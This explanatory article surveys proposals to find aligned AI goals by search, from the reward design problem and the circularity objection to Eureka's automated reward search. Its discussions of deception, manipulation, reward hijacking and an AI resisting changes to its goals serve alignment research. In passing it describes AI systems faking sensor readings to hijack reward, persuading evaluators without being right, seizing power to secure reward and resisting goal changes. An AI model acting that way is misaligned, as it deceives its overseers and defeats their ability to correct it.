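# Using machine learning to find a goal for aligned AI

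## What it means to search for a goal

Nobody knows how to write down a goal that would be safe to give a very capable AI system. Some researchers have therefore proposed using machine learning, or another kind of automated search, to find one. This proposal is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend and would endorse. The idea is appealing because machine learning already produces programs that do things no programmer could have written out as rules.

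Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, use a thought experiment to show why it is hard to write the goal by hand. They imagine a genie that can remake the universe and will enforce any moral principles it is given to the letter, and they treat a sufficiently powerful AI as its real counterpart. If told to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that each run one pleasant experience in a loop. The surest way to minimize human suffering would be to kill everyone painlessly. An AI that aims to satisfy human desires might find it easier to rewire people until they want only to lie on the ground. Rules have similar problems, because "do not harm humans" needs a definition of harm, and defining it by pain signals in the brain raises the same kind of difficulty as maximizing pleasure.

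Muehlhauser and Helm concede that they have not tested every moral theory this way, and they list many that they leave out, including Kantian and contractarian theories. Their argument also depends heavily on the genie being literal-minded. Still, the examples make it hard to trust any short formula with that much power behind it.

### The ingredients of a search

In *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, Cotra describes machine learning as a search over computer programs, using tic-tac-toe as an example. Someone who plays badly could find a program that plays well by listing every possible strategy, making the strategies play one another, and keeping the one that wins most often.

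This procedure has four ingredients. The search space is the set of all candidates, here every function that takes the moves so far and returns a legal next move. The data are the cases on which the candidates are tested, here the games themselves; for a program that labels photographs, they would be photographs that people have labeled. The criterion scores each candidate 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The fourth ingredient is a method for producing better candidates. The crudest method is to try every candidate, which is infeasible when the space is large. Local search starts from a random strategy, changes a few of its moves, keeps the new version if it beats the old one, and repeats.

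Deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's leading systems, is a refined local search. Its candidates are settings of a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Random changes to so many numbers would rarely improve the score, so the usual method, gradient descent, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the score, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it.

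The person in Cotra's example needs to know what counts as a win in tic-tac-toe, which the rules define, but does not need to be good at the game.

A search for a goal has the same parts, with candidate goals in place of strategies. The search space might contain reward functions written as short programs, rankings of possible futures, or sets of principles in plain English. The data might be simulated environments or records of what people chose and approved of. The method could range from exhaustive trial to a language model that drafts and revises proposals. The criterion is hard to specify because no rulebook exists for good goals, and critics object that writing one would require the knowledge the search was meant to produce. The search also assumes that the space contains a safe goal, which may be false if the space is small enough to search. This problem doesn't arise in tic-tac-toe,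 where the space contains every strategy and therefore a strong one.

### Four things called a goal

Discussions of the proposal use the word "goal" for at least four different things, and a search that finds one of them has not necessarily found the others. The example of a robot arm that has to lift a cube helps to distinguish them. It comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for automating the design of rewards.

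The designer's intention is what the designer wants to happen. In this case, the arm should pick up the cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The intention also includes requirements nobody thought to mention, such as the arm not jerking while it does so.

A utility function ranks whole outcomes by how good they are. It might rank a world in which the cube stays up above one in which it falls. A reward function assigns a number to what an agent does, and training tries to raise that number. For the cube, it might add up three terms, for reaching, lifting and holding. *Utility versus Reward function* explains that utility attaches to states of the world, and an agent can make good states more likely without ever receiving any utility. Reward, by contrast, depends on the agent's past actions and observations and arrives as the agent goes along. Muehlhauser and Helm warn that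 an agent whose only aim is reward may hijack the mechanism that issues it. An arm of that kind could get its reward from a faked sensor reading, but the fake would not improve the outcome's rank under a utility function over the actual cube's position.

A trained system may not pursue the goal it was trained for. Vladimir Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) distinguishes being optimised for something from optimising for it. Manufacturers have heavily optimised the bottle cap, for example, but it has no goal. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Training uses the reward to adjust the agent's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) between actions, but the policy does not use the reward when choosing an action. The policy's goal, if it has one, can therefore differ from the reward that shaped it.

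*Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes three levels: the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what the designer wants but may not always match it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the gaps between these levels. Goal misspecification means that the goal a developer or user gives a system is an imperfect proxy for the one they intended. In one experiment the report describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Goal misgeneralisation means that a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training.

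A search for a better goal most directly addresses misspecification. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described this danger as a system that is extremely good at optimizing a utility function that "isn't quite right". In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge quotes that remark and adds that misalignment has other sources. For example, COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, picked up racial biases from the past court decisions in its training data, and Boge does not attribute this to a badly chosen objective.

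### Reward and fitness

Reinforcement learning has an exact version of the search for a goal, which researchers call the reward design problem:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

The formula reads most easily from the inside out. $R$ is one candidate reward function, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the search space, the set of all the candidates. $\mathcal{A}_M$ is a training procedure. It takes $R$, trains an agent on it in an environment $M$, and returns the agent's policy. $F$ then scores that policy. $F$ is the criterion of the search, and the reward design literature calls it fitness. Because chance enters into training, the same reward can produce a good agent on one run and a poor one on the next, so $\mathbb{E}$ takes the expected value, an average over such runs. The expression $\arg\max$ picks out whichever candidate has the highest average,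 and $R^*$ is the name for that winner. (The sign $\in$, "is a member of", allows for ties.)

In the cube task, $F$ might be the share of attempts that end in a successful two-second hold, so an agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts scores 0.8. $F$ does not depend on how much reward the agent collected. If the reward function gave a large reward for waving the arm, an agent that only waved its arm would collect a lot of reward but have a fitness of zero.

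The separation of reward from fitness comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). The paper takes the idea from evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success, while the animals themselves feel hunger, pain and curiosity. It defines fitness as a score for the whole history of an agent's life, and the optimal reward function as the one that leads the agent to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments.

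*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a trade-off that helps explain why fitness itself isn't used as the reward. A reward given only when a robot finishes its task may match the designer's intention well, but the robot receives it so rarely that it has little to learn from. Extra points for partial progress speed up learning, but they can teach the robot to do something the designer didn't intend.

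Singh and colleagues showed how much the best reward can differ from fitness. They placed a simulated agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained one point of fitness for each time step it was not hungry. Water added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and once its thirst was gone, it had a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty again at each step. The search space held 3,240 reward functions, each assigning numbers to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Singh and colleagues trained agents on all of them, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

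Many of these reward functions beat all those that depended only on hunger. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalized thirst even though thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every function that did better than the best hunger-only one had such a penalty. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, and a designer would probably not have guessed the best values. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive kept the agent from eating often enough.

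In another experiment, the reward differed more from the fitness measure. Food was in closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, no food appeared during the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded the agent for opening boxes. Agents trained on it practised opening boxes during the first half and could feed themselves as soon as food appeared.

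These are real discoveries by search and the proposal's best small-scale precedent, but they are discoveries about how to teach an agent. Singh and colleagues fixed the fitness function in advance, and nothing in the search could revise it. The winning reward made up for the limits of a simple learner with a finite life. It nudged the learner towards water because the learner was slow to work out that drinking leads to eating. The reward design problem is to find the reward that makes a particular agent do well on a given test, and it doesn't cover whether the test captures what anyone wants.

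### Which part of the work a search could do

A comment on *Superintelligence 20*, an online reading group's notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes three tasks in giving an AI a goal: deciding what people want, stating it formally, and making it the AI's motivation. A search can help with each in a different way.

A search helps least with deciding what people want. In a 1984 passage that Muehlhauser and Helm quote, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called it self-deception to think that we know what we want and only lack the words, because human goals are themselves ambiguous. Muehlhauser and Helm also describe an experiment in which men pointed to the more attractive of two faces in photographs, and researchers then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they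 had just rejected. A search could still help by showing people what a candidate goal would lead to before they commit to it, but they would still have to choose between candidates themselves or rely on a criterion that somebody had chosen earlier.

Stating a goal formally is the more natural job for a search, at least when people can recognize what they want but cannot define it. *Brute force searching for alignment* proposes taking a property that nobody knows how to define and building many toy worlds that test for it. In one, an agent must maximize the number of blue blocks, and mirrors produce reflections that only look like blue blocks. A capable AI then searches for a short program, a few pages at most, that behaves well in all the worlds. The code has to be short and the worlds varied so that the program cannot succeed by memorizing answers. People would then read the winning program,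 try to work out why it succeeds, and treat it as an idea to examine rather than trust.

The plan makes the large assumption that the AI doing the search will safely maximize any function people can program. It also assumes that the property has a simple core, which one respondent doubted for corrigibility (the disposition to accept correction from people) and for the absence of deception. Another comment raised the worry that a search this demanding might need a very advanced AI, in which case people might have to understand the property before they could use the method to look for it. Having people read the winner at the end is still sensible, because they can reject it if it passed the tests for the wrong reason.

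Training is a search over policies, so search is already used, imperfectly, to make a system pursue the goal. But writing the goal down as a formula does not make a system pursue it. Mikulik points out that even if we proved an objective was safe, we would still have to get it into the agent.

*Superintelligence 20* quotes at length from a review of Bostrom's book by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who thinks this worry is overblown. Davis expected that getting an AI to understand ordinary human ethics would be one of the easier problems in the field, and he saw no technical difficulty in getting it to act on that understanding. He seems largely right about the first point, since current language models discuss everyday morality with ease. His second point is much weaker. A con artist understands what the victim would object to and does it anyway, and Davis himself observes that an AI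 would need a good grasp of morality to manipulate people.

### Earlier proposals

The idea that a machine might work out ethics for itself predates modern machine learning. In 1982 the statistician I. J. Good, who had earlier introduced the concept of an intelligence explosion, imagined giving a machine many examples of ethical discussion and of behaviour that people call ethical. From these it would form one or more general theories of ethics, detailed enough to apply to most realistic situations. Muehlhauser and Helm thought this approach unsafe for a very powerful AI, because the AI might learn a coincidental pattern in the examples and would also create situations unlike any the examples covered.

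Bostrom's 2014 book set ideas of this kind side by side, under the name of the value-loading problem: how to cause an AI to pursue human goals. *Superintelligence 20* summarizes the opening part of his list, which has five methods:

- Explicit coding: programmers write the desired values into the system by hand.
- Evolutionary selection: since evolution gave humans values that humans like, artificial selection among digital agents might do the same.
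- Reinforcement learning: people reward a learner for acting in line with their values, in the hope that it picks the values up.
- Value accretion: the AI starts out with machinery for acquiring values from experience, much as people seem to.
- Motivational scaffolding: the AI begins with interim goals, and its designers replace them once its concepts are rich enough to express the real ones.

A search is supposed to spare people from having to code a goal explicitly. Bostrom objected that explicit coding would require moral terms to be defined, ultimately, in terms of machine operations and the contents of memory. Evolutionary selection and reinforcement learning are searches in the full sense. Evolutionary selection uses a selection test as its criterion, and reinforcement learning uses a reward signal. Value accretion requires people to design the machinery that acquires values rather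 than the values themselves.

Motivational scaffolding addresses a timing problem. An unintelligent system cannot represent human values, and a superintelligent one may resist changes to its goals. One participant in the reading group's discussion thought the method could also leave the formal statement of values to the AI, because the AI's own concepts would replace the definitions that people cannot write. Bostrom's chapter then turns to value learning, in which the AI infers what people value from evidence. Value learning has since become the most developed form of the idea.

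## The argument that the search is circular

Any search for a goal needs a criterion, and the main objection to the proposal is that nobody could write a good enough criterion without already having the goal. The argument has three premises:

1. A search returns whichever candidate its criterion ranks highest.
2. It therefore returns an aligned goal only if the criterion ranks an aligned goal above all the misaligned ones.
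3. A criterion that does this already contains the specification of what people want, and that specification is what was missing.

The argument is that the search presupposes its own result. A short version appears in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about wishes that go wrong. One reader asked whether there was a safe way to wish for a dangerous genie to behave like a safe one. Another replied, "If you can rigorously define Safety, you've already solved the Safety Problem."

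Premise 1 is close to a definition, but it assumes an ideal search. Real searches stop early or get stuck, so one could return a good goal even though its criterion ranks some bad goal higher. But nobody would know the goal was good without checking it against a better criterion. Premise 2 holds only relative to the search space. If the space contains three goals, the criterion has to rank only those three correctly and can be wrong about all others.

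Most of the dispute concerns premise 3. In the notation of the reward design problem, $F$ scores the result of training an agent on a candidate. Suppose $F$ gave the right score to every possible result, including results nobody has thought of. $F$ would then rank outcomes correctly by how good they are, so it would already be the kind of utility function the designers wanted, and they could use it as the AI's goal. A search might still find a reward from which an agent learns the goal faster, as it did for Singh and colleagues' thirsty agents, but the designers would learn nothing new from it about what the goal should be.

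*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment is testable, in principle, only relative to a specified target, and that "human values" is far too broad to serve as one. It also cites Eckersley, who used impossibility results from social choice theory (the study of how to combine many people's preferences) to show that no single objective can meet every reasonable demand. On that view, premise 2 assumes too much because it refers to "aligned" goals without specifying whom they are aligned with.

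### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's essay supports premise 3 with a thought experiment. Someone in a wheelchair has an elderly mother trapped in a burning building and owns a device called an Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user sets it for heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads. To get as much of something as possible, the user can write a "future function" that scores outcomes, with higher scores making a reset less likely.

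The pump can't process English, but it has 3D scanners and can match patterns. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders and has the pump pick out the body attached to them. The user then makes a reset less likely the farther she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and every future function carries a huge penalty for outcomes in which the user presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them.

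In search terms, the future function is the criterion, possible futures are the candidates, and the method is nearly perfect. A search over goals that scores each goal by the future it leads to would have the same problem. Patching the criterion doesn't help much. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-floor window and breaks her neck. The user wants her alive, unburned, not traumatized and still in touch with her family. The user would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of another person. Yudkowsky thinks the user would have to keep adding patches until they covered the user's judgment of every possible course of events, and concludes: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

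The Regret Button doesn't get around this problem, even though it uses the user's own reaction as the test. The pump avoids outcomes in which the button is pressed, and a press is only a proxy for regret. If an outcome kills the user, the user can't press the button.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is too strong. The wish for heads is tiny and harmless, because an ordinary coin flip satisfies it. A commenter on the essay also points out that some errors matter little. A genie asked for long life might choose wrongly between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance, but the wisher would barely mind. The wisher would mind very much about being turned into a fungal colony, and that preference is easy to work out. A criterion can therefore omit much fine detail, but it must rule out any disaster the search can reach, and those disasters are harder to list beforehand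 when the search is stronger.

In a note from May 2024, Yudkowsky says that the essay is about how complex human values are, and was never meant to show that a superintelligence couldn't understand them. The argument therefore allows that an AI might predict perfectly well that the user would hate the explosion, but the criterion would still have to use that prediction.

### A care robot with three candidate goals

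A smaller example shows where the missing information enters. Suppose designers want a goal for a robot that looks after an elderly woman in a care home. Their search space contains three candidates: that she is comfortable, that she says she is comfortable, and that she makes no complaint. They test the candidates on records of ten afternoons. On six of them she was comfortable and told the robot so. On the other four she was in pain and complained about it. Each candidate assigns an afternoon 1 if its condition was met and 0 if it wasn't.

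All three candidates give the same ten marks, and the designers agree with every one. A criterion that counts correct marks gives each candidate ten out of ten. To separate them, the designers need afternoons on which comfort, speech and silence come apart:

| Afternoon | She is comfortable | She says she is comfortable | She makes no complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6: comfortable, and says so | 1 | 1 | 1 |
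| 7–10: in pain, and complains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11: in pain, but says she is fine | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12: in pain, too weak to speak | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Afternoon 11 distinguishes her actual comfort from the other two candidates, and afternoon 12 distinguishes those two from each other. A machine could have proposed both cases by looking for situations where the candidates disagree, but it could not have supplied the right marks.

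Somebody has to establish that she was in pain on afternoon 11, which a nurse could do by examining her. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that even perfectly specified intentions are not enough without an accurate picture of the situation. Somebody also has to decide whether the pain makes the afternoon a failure. A nurse would probably say that it does. The woman might say that she prefers to keep her pain to herself and wants the robot to take her at her word, in which case the right mark is 1 and actual comfort is ruled out as the goal. The result of the search depends on which answer is used.

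Suppose the designers side with the nurse, and the comfort goal wins with a score of twelve out of twelve. On a thirteenth afternoon, the robot sedates the woman so heavily that she feels no discomfort and sleeps through a visit from her daughter. This counts as a success under the winning goal. If the designers object, then none of their candidate goals was right, and there was no evidence of this in the first twelve afternoons.

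Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out when a short test can be enough. They wanted something like a driving test, a few questions that would reveal whether any given robot shares a person's values. They count a robot's policy $\pi'$ as aligned, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if

$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi'}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

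Here $R$ is the person's reward function. $V_R^*(s)$ is the highest expected reward, measured by $R$, that any policy could achieve from situation $s$ onwards, and $V_R^{\pi'}(s)$ is the expected reward of the robot's policy. An aligned robot's expected reward is never more than $\epsilon$ below the highest possible.

Brown and colleagues prove that a short test can verify exact alignment if the robot consistently maximizes a reward function that is a weighted sum of features known to both the person and the robot. For the care robot, the features might be pain, speech and complaints, and the test could ask about the weight of each. If the person can design the test environments, two are enough to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments. Watching behaviour in one environment is much less informative, because a robot that gives every feature a weight of zero is indifferent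 between all behaviours and could still behave perfectly during the test.

These results count against one reading of premise 3, because a criterion can be very short. They support another, because Brown and colleagues take the person's reward function $R$ as the ground truth, and the program that writes the test has to start from it. If the person can't state $R$, the program has to infer it from their answers to other questions.

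### Examples in place of a definition

One reply to premise 3 is that marking examples may be enough. The care home's designers marked some good afternoons without ever defining one. In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion*, adamShimi (2021) calls a list of examples an "extensive definition". Such a definition is only partial, because it allows every model of the concept that agrees with the examples. adamShimi considers it most useful as a first step, or where the application doesn't demand much formality. Programmers do something similar when they list inputs and desired outputs before writing a function.

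Philosophers call an old version of this puzzle the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* explains that we seem to need examples of knowledge before we can choose a criterion for it, and a criterion before we can identify the examples. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm distinguished particularists, who start from clear cases, from methodists, who start from a criterion. According to the same encyclopedia's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, he thought that nobody could settle the choice without going in a circle or begging the question, but he adopted a common-sense particularism anyway. People who mark afternoons are particularists about goals, as Chisholm was about knowledge.

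Their difficulty is that many concepts fit the same list. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky criticizes a 2001 plan by Bill Hibbard. Simple machines would learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and designers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic goal. Yudkowsky had said that such an AI would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that a superintelligence would hardly be fooled by something any human can see through.

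Yudkowsky answers that the AI could see every difference between a person and a molecular smiley face and still put both under "smile", because its training examples included no molecular faces. A concept that includes them and a concept that excludes them fit the examples equally well. Which one is correct depends on what the person who labeled the examples wants.

He also counts the possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images. A concept sorts every image into a yes or a no, so there are $2^{2^{65536}}$ possible concepts. Each labeled image eliminates half of the remaining concepts. A learner with no built-in leaning towards some concepts would therefore need $2^{65536}$ labels to single out the right one, one for every possible image. In practice, almost all of the narrowing comes from this leaning, which is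 called inductive bias.

Testing on fresh examples may not reveal a bad leaning. Yudkowsky retells a story, which he says may not be true, about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. The network correctly classified another 100 photographs they had held back, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers' tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. The held-back photographs had the same flaw, so testing on them could not expose the mistake. Similarly, more afternoons with a woman who always speaks her mind would never distinguish between the care robot's three goals.

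Progress in machine learning has weakened Yudkowsky's case considerably. His essay uses chess as a comparison and dismisses the hope of getting a good player by training a neural network on sequences of winning and losing moves, but networks trained on records of games now play well. Image generators produce convincing faces even though nobody gave them a definition of a face. The inductive bias of modern networks evidently matches human concepts much of the time, so examples can guide a search further than one would expect from the number of possible concepts.

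They still leave room for very different goals. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a small language model on the same chat transcripts, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Since the transcripts were identical, the difference came from the reasons the researchers had supplied in words.

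So the reply is right that designers don't need a definition. They still need people to choose and label the examples, and some reason to expect that the learner will generalize from them the way people would.

### Improving the criterion in rounds

Another reply is that the criterion can start out weak and get better, with each system helping to judge the next. Paul Christiano (2019), in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, examines this idea in an idealized setting. He imagines a magic box called Opt. It takes any program $U$ that gives a score to strings of $n$ binary digits, and returns the string with the highest score:

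$$\text{Opt}(U) = \arg\max_{x} U(x)$$

Opt does this with only $n$ times the computation needed to score one string. For strings of 100 digits, that is equivalent to 100 evaluations, whereas trying every string would take about $10^{30}$.

Such a box makes it easy to build a dangerous AI. Designers collect data from many sensors, including one that registers reward. They use Opt to find a program that predicts the data, then use it again to find a policy that gets high reward according to that program. Over a long enough period, the policy may gain power to secure its reward. Christiano asks whether the same box could produce an equally capable AI that is aligned. Opt already handles the search, so the only difficulty is choosing $U$.

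His usual approach, iterated amplification, has no single fixed $U$. The current system helps people produce the feedback that trains the next one. This fits the small steps of local search, the method Cotra illustrated with tic-tac-toe, because the current policy can help define the objective at every step. In the care home, an early robot might only flag odd afternoons for the nurse. The flags would help the nurse mark afternoons more accurately, and a robot trained on the better marks might learn to notice a wince when someone says "I'm fine".

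Wei Dai, another researcher, asked how anyone would know that a training step that improves the system at its main task doesn't make it worse at evaluation. Christiano replied that half the training could go to the main task and half to evaluation, and conceded that the system might sometimes get worse at either. He also listed unsolved difficulties: the evaluation work keeps changing as the system changes, and doing both jobs mustn't be much harder than doing one. Losses could also compound. If each round kept 95% of the previous round's good judgement and nothing restored the rest, about 60% would remain after ten rounds.

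In another exchange under the post, Christiano suggested using Opt to look for any input on which a finished policy behaves badly. A commenter, Ofer, doubted that people could write a program that recognizes bad behaviour on every input. Christiano replied that writing one was the hope, though he expected to get most of it from Opt as well. This raises the circularity problem again, because Opt would need a scoring program to find the recognizer, and somebody would have to write that scoring program or find it with another search.

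Rounds of improvement look promising for the factual part of the care robot's problem, whether the woman is in pain. They look less promising for deciding whether her pain should count when she would rather hide it. Better information may help people make that decision, but they still have to make it. The method also depends on judging being easier than inventing. Christiano doesn't present any of this as solved. *Aligning a toy model of optimization* treats a clear argument for impossibility as a useful outcome too, because it would show what a solution must look like in more realistic cases.

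### Searching for an idea instead of a goal

Donald Hobson's *Brute force searching for alignment*, the proposal with the blue blocks and mirrors, changes the purpose of the search to producing a result that people read but never deploy. Hobson calls the idea speculative. It came to him while he was writing a short story for a workshop.

He uses the term "non-malign optimization" for the assumption that the searching AI will safely maximize whatever people can program. The problems he has in mind are pursuing a goal that the agent can't observe directly, behaving corrigibly and not being deceptive.

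The toy worlds are gridworlds, small simulated environments laid out in squares. In the blue-block worlds, the agent can create and destroy blocks but sees only its immediate surroundings. Designers may write most of the agent's code and leave a few gaps for the AI to fill, and they may combine code that all the worlds share with code specific to one world. Hobson wants the result to be code short enough to fit on a postcard, which people could have written themselves if they had understood the problem.

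His model of success comes from games. If someone put 100 different two-player games with no element of chance into the setup, the search should discover minimax, the method of looking ahead through the possible moves on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for you. A person who had never heard of minimax could read the program, try it on some toy problems and work out why it wins.

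He lists five conditions for the approach to work:

- The problem has a mathematically simple core.
- People will know the core when they see it.
- The core carries over from toy problems to real ones.
- Few simple tricks work only on toy problems.
- People can easily devise a reasonable number of gridworlds.

Minimax plausibly meets all the criteria. A full account of human values almost certainly isn't simple enough, if Yudkowsky is even roughly right. Hobson doesn't include such an account among his targets.

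The blue-block search isn't circular, because the simulator knows how many real blocks exist and can score every agent exactly. People lack a method for an agent that can't see the count, but a search can find one when the test of success is clear. Corrigibility is harder, because designers have to decide for each world what counts as accepting correction. Those decisions define corrigibility by examples, and such definitions have gaps. One commenter described the plan as a way to turn a list of examples into a program by brute force.

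If corrigibility and non-deceptiveness have no simple core, a reply under the post suggests looking for a simpler part of them. Researchers had already done this with myopia, which roughly means caring only about the immediate step, as a more tractable part of non-deceptiveness. The worry that the search would need a very advanced AI seems more serious, because assuming that such an AI would optimize without being malign would mean assuming much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. This is still a smaller assumption than a solution to the whole problem, because the AI has to maximize a score in toy worlds without causing harm but doesn't have to know what people want.

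### Circle or regress

Whether a search for a goal is viciously circular depends on what checks the criterion. The search would be viciously circular if designers asked an AI for a goal and checked the answer only against that AI's own opinion. A commenter on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* joked that formalizing human morality looks hopeless, so perhaps an AI could help.

More often the structure is a regress, in which each criterion is checked against a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* notes that a regress may itself be a reason to reject a theory, or may only reveal a separate fault. The regress in the care home is short, because the search relies on the marks, which rely on the nurse's judgement. Someone could ask what makes the nurse right and refer the case to an ethics committee, but sooner or later people accept a judgement that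 no further test supports. The nurse may be mistaken, which is a serious but separate fault. The search still isn't circular, because the nurse's judgement existed before it and doesn't depend on it.

A language model that marks afternoon 11 was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so its mark indirectly reflects human judgement, and asking for it has some value. But designers can't tell whether the mark reflects that judgement accurately or is a mistake without eventually checking with people.

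Premise 3 therefore relies on an ambiguity in the word "missing". Nobody has a written specification of what people want, but people do have dispositions to judge particular outcomes, however inconsistent and incomplete, and a search can use those dispositions.

### How much the criterion has to contain

A search might need much less from people than an entire human morality. If exactly one of $N$ candidates is right, and each yes-or-no answer eliminates half of those that remain, then $\log_2 N$ answers, rounded up, are enough to find it. Choosing among the care robot's three goals takes two answers, which came from afternoons 11 and 12. Picking one of Singh and colleagues' 3,240 reward functions would take 12, and picking one of a million candidates would take 20.

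The saving is partly an illusion, because it assumes that the right candidate is in the space. Whoever chose the care robot's three candidates had already thought about comfort, and still left out the daughter's visit. If the space is large enough to be sure of including a good goal, the numbers are again like those for images. Designers can move information between the criterion, the examples, the choice of candidates and the learner's inductive bias, but the search itself can't create information about what people want. The circularity argument proves that much, so an AI couldn't find the right goal with no human contribution.

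The argument doesn't prove that people must write a complete definition, or that good goals are rare. *Chaining the evil genie* objects to a routine in which one person proposes a goal, another thinks of a catastrophe that satisfies it to the letter, and they repeat this until the first person gives up. The post accepts the routine as a good argument that most goals would be misaligned. But a run of failures, such as the Outcome Pump, doesn't show that a safe goal is impossible, or even difficult to find. "Safe" in the post means only that the goal doesn't put humanity's survival at risk, and a criterion for that could leave out many things the person in the wheelchair cared about, such as the dog.

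## Searching for a reward function when success can be measured

According to the circularity argument, the hard part of searching for a goal is the criterion for judging candidates. In simulated robotics, someone has often already written that criterion. A simulator can check whether a drawer is open or measure how fast a robot is running, and it can do so thousands of times. Here the candidates are reward functions, and the criterion is the fitness $F$ from the reward design problem.

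Robotics researchers want to automate reward design because writing rewards by hand is slow and unreliable. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards suboptimal. Using the success check as the reward rarely works. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian et al., 2026), robots trained that way on 12 tabletop tasks had a success rate of 17%, compared with 74% with the benchmark's hand-written rewards and 87% to 90% with rewards found by automated search.

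### From trying everything to writing code

Singh and colleagues could try every reward in their search space because each candidate was only a few numbers. Larger spaces need a method that skips most of the candidates. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) used an evolutionary method, which keeps a population of small programs and makes new ones by altering and recombining those that score best. Gradient methods adjust the numbers in a reward much as gradient descent adjusts a network's weights. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, searching over programs took many evaluations, while more structured methods, such as gradient methods, needed a fixed family of rewards or access to the agent's inner workings.

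Language models were a better source of candidates, because they can write a plausible reward function from a description of the task instead of altering code at random. Eureka gives GPT-4 a short task description and the source code of the simulated environment, with any existing reward function removed. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in each of five rounds, and the whole search runs five times, producing up to 400 candidates per task.

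Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. On 83% of the tasks, its rewards beat those written by the experts who had designed the tasks, and the average normalized improvement was 52%. A simulated five-fingered hand trained with one of its rewards learned to spin a pen, which no earlier system had done. It first learned to turn the pen to random orientations and then practised the spinning sequence.

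Most of the winning rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, especially on harder tasks, and a few correlated negatively but still did much better than the human-written ones. When Ma and colleagues started the search from the human reward, it worked at least as well as ordinary Eureka on every task they tried, even where the human reward was poor. They suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. A search can make up for that weakness because it can test each combination with a training run.

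### One round of the search

Eureka and its successors nearly all repeat the same loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example from an actual Eureka run, in which a robot arm had to press a button:

1. Generate: the language model wrote eight reward functions from the task description and the environment's code.
2. Verify: the system checked that the code ran. All eight candidates passed.
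3. Train: a separate policy learned from each reward for one million time steps.
4. Evaluate: the benchmark measured how often each policy pressed the button. The best reward, A, led to 89% success, and the worst, H, led to 0%.
5. Select: Eureka kept A and dropped the other seven.
6. Revise: the language model received figures showing how the parts of A, such as the terms for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. It used them to write an improved version, and the next round began.

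The same model wrote all eight rewards for the same task, so sensible-looking code is a poor guide to what an agent will learn from a reward. Some methods try to filter out bad rewards before training, which takes a lot of compute. One of them, CARD, records earlier attempts at the task and rejects a new reward if it doesn't rank the successful attempts above the failed ones.

Generating many candidates helps. When Lee and colleagues raised the number of candidates per round from one to eight in their system, success rose from 20% to 100%. The evidence on revision is more mixed. Eureka did better with two rounds than with the same number of candidates generated in a single round, and its score fell by 28.6% when Ma and colleagues removed the figures on each part of the reward.

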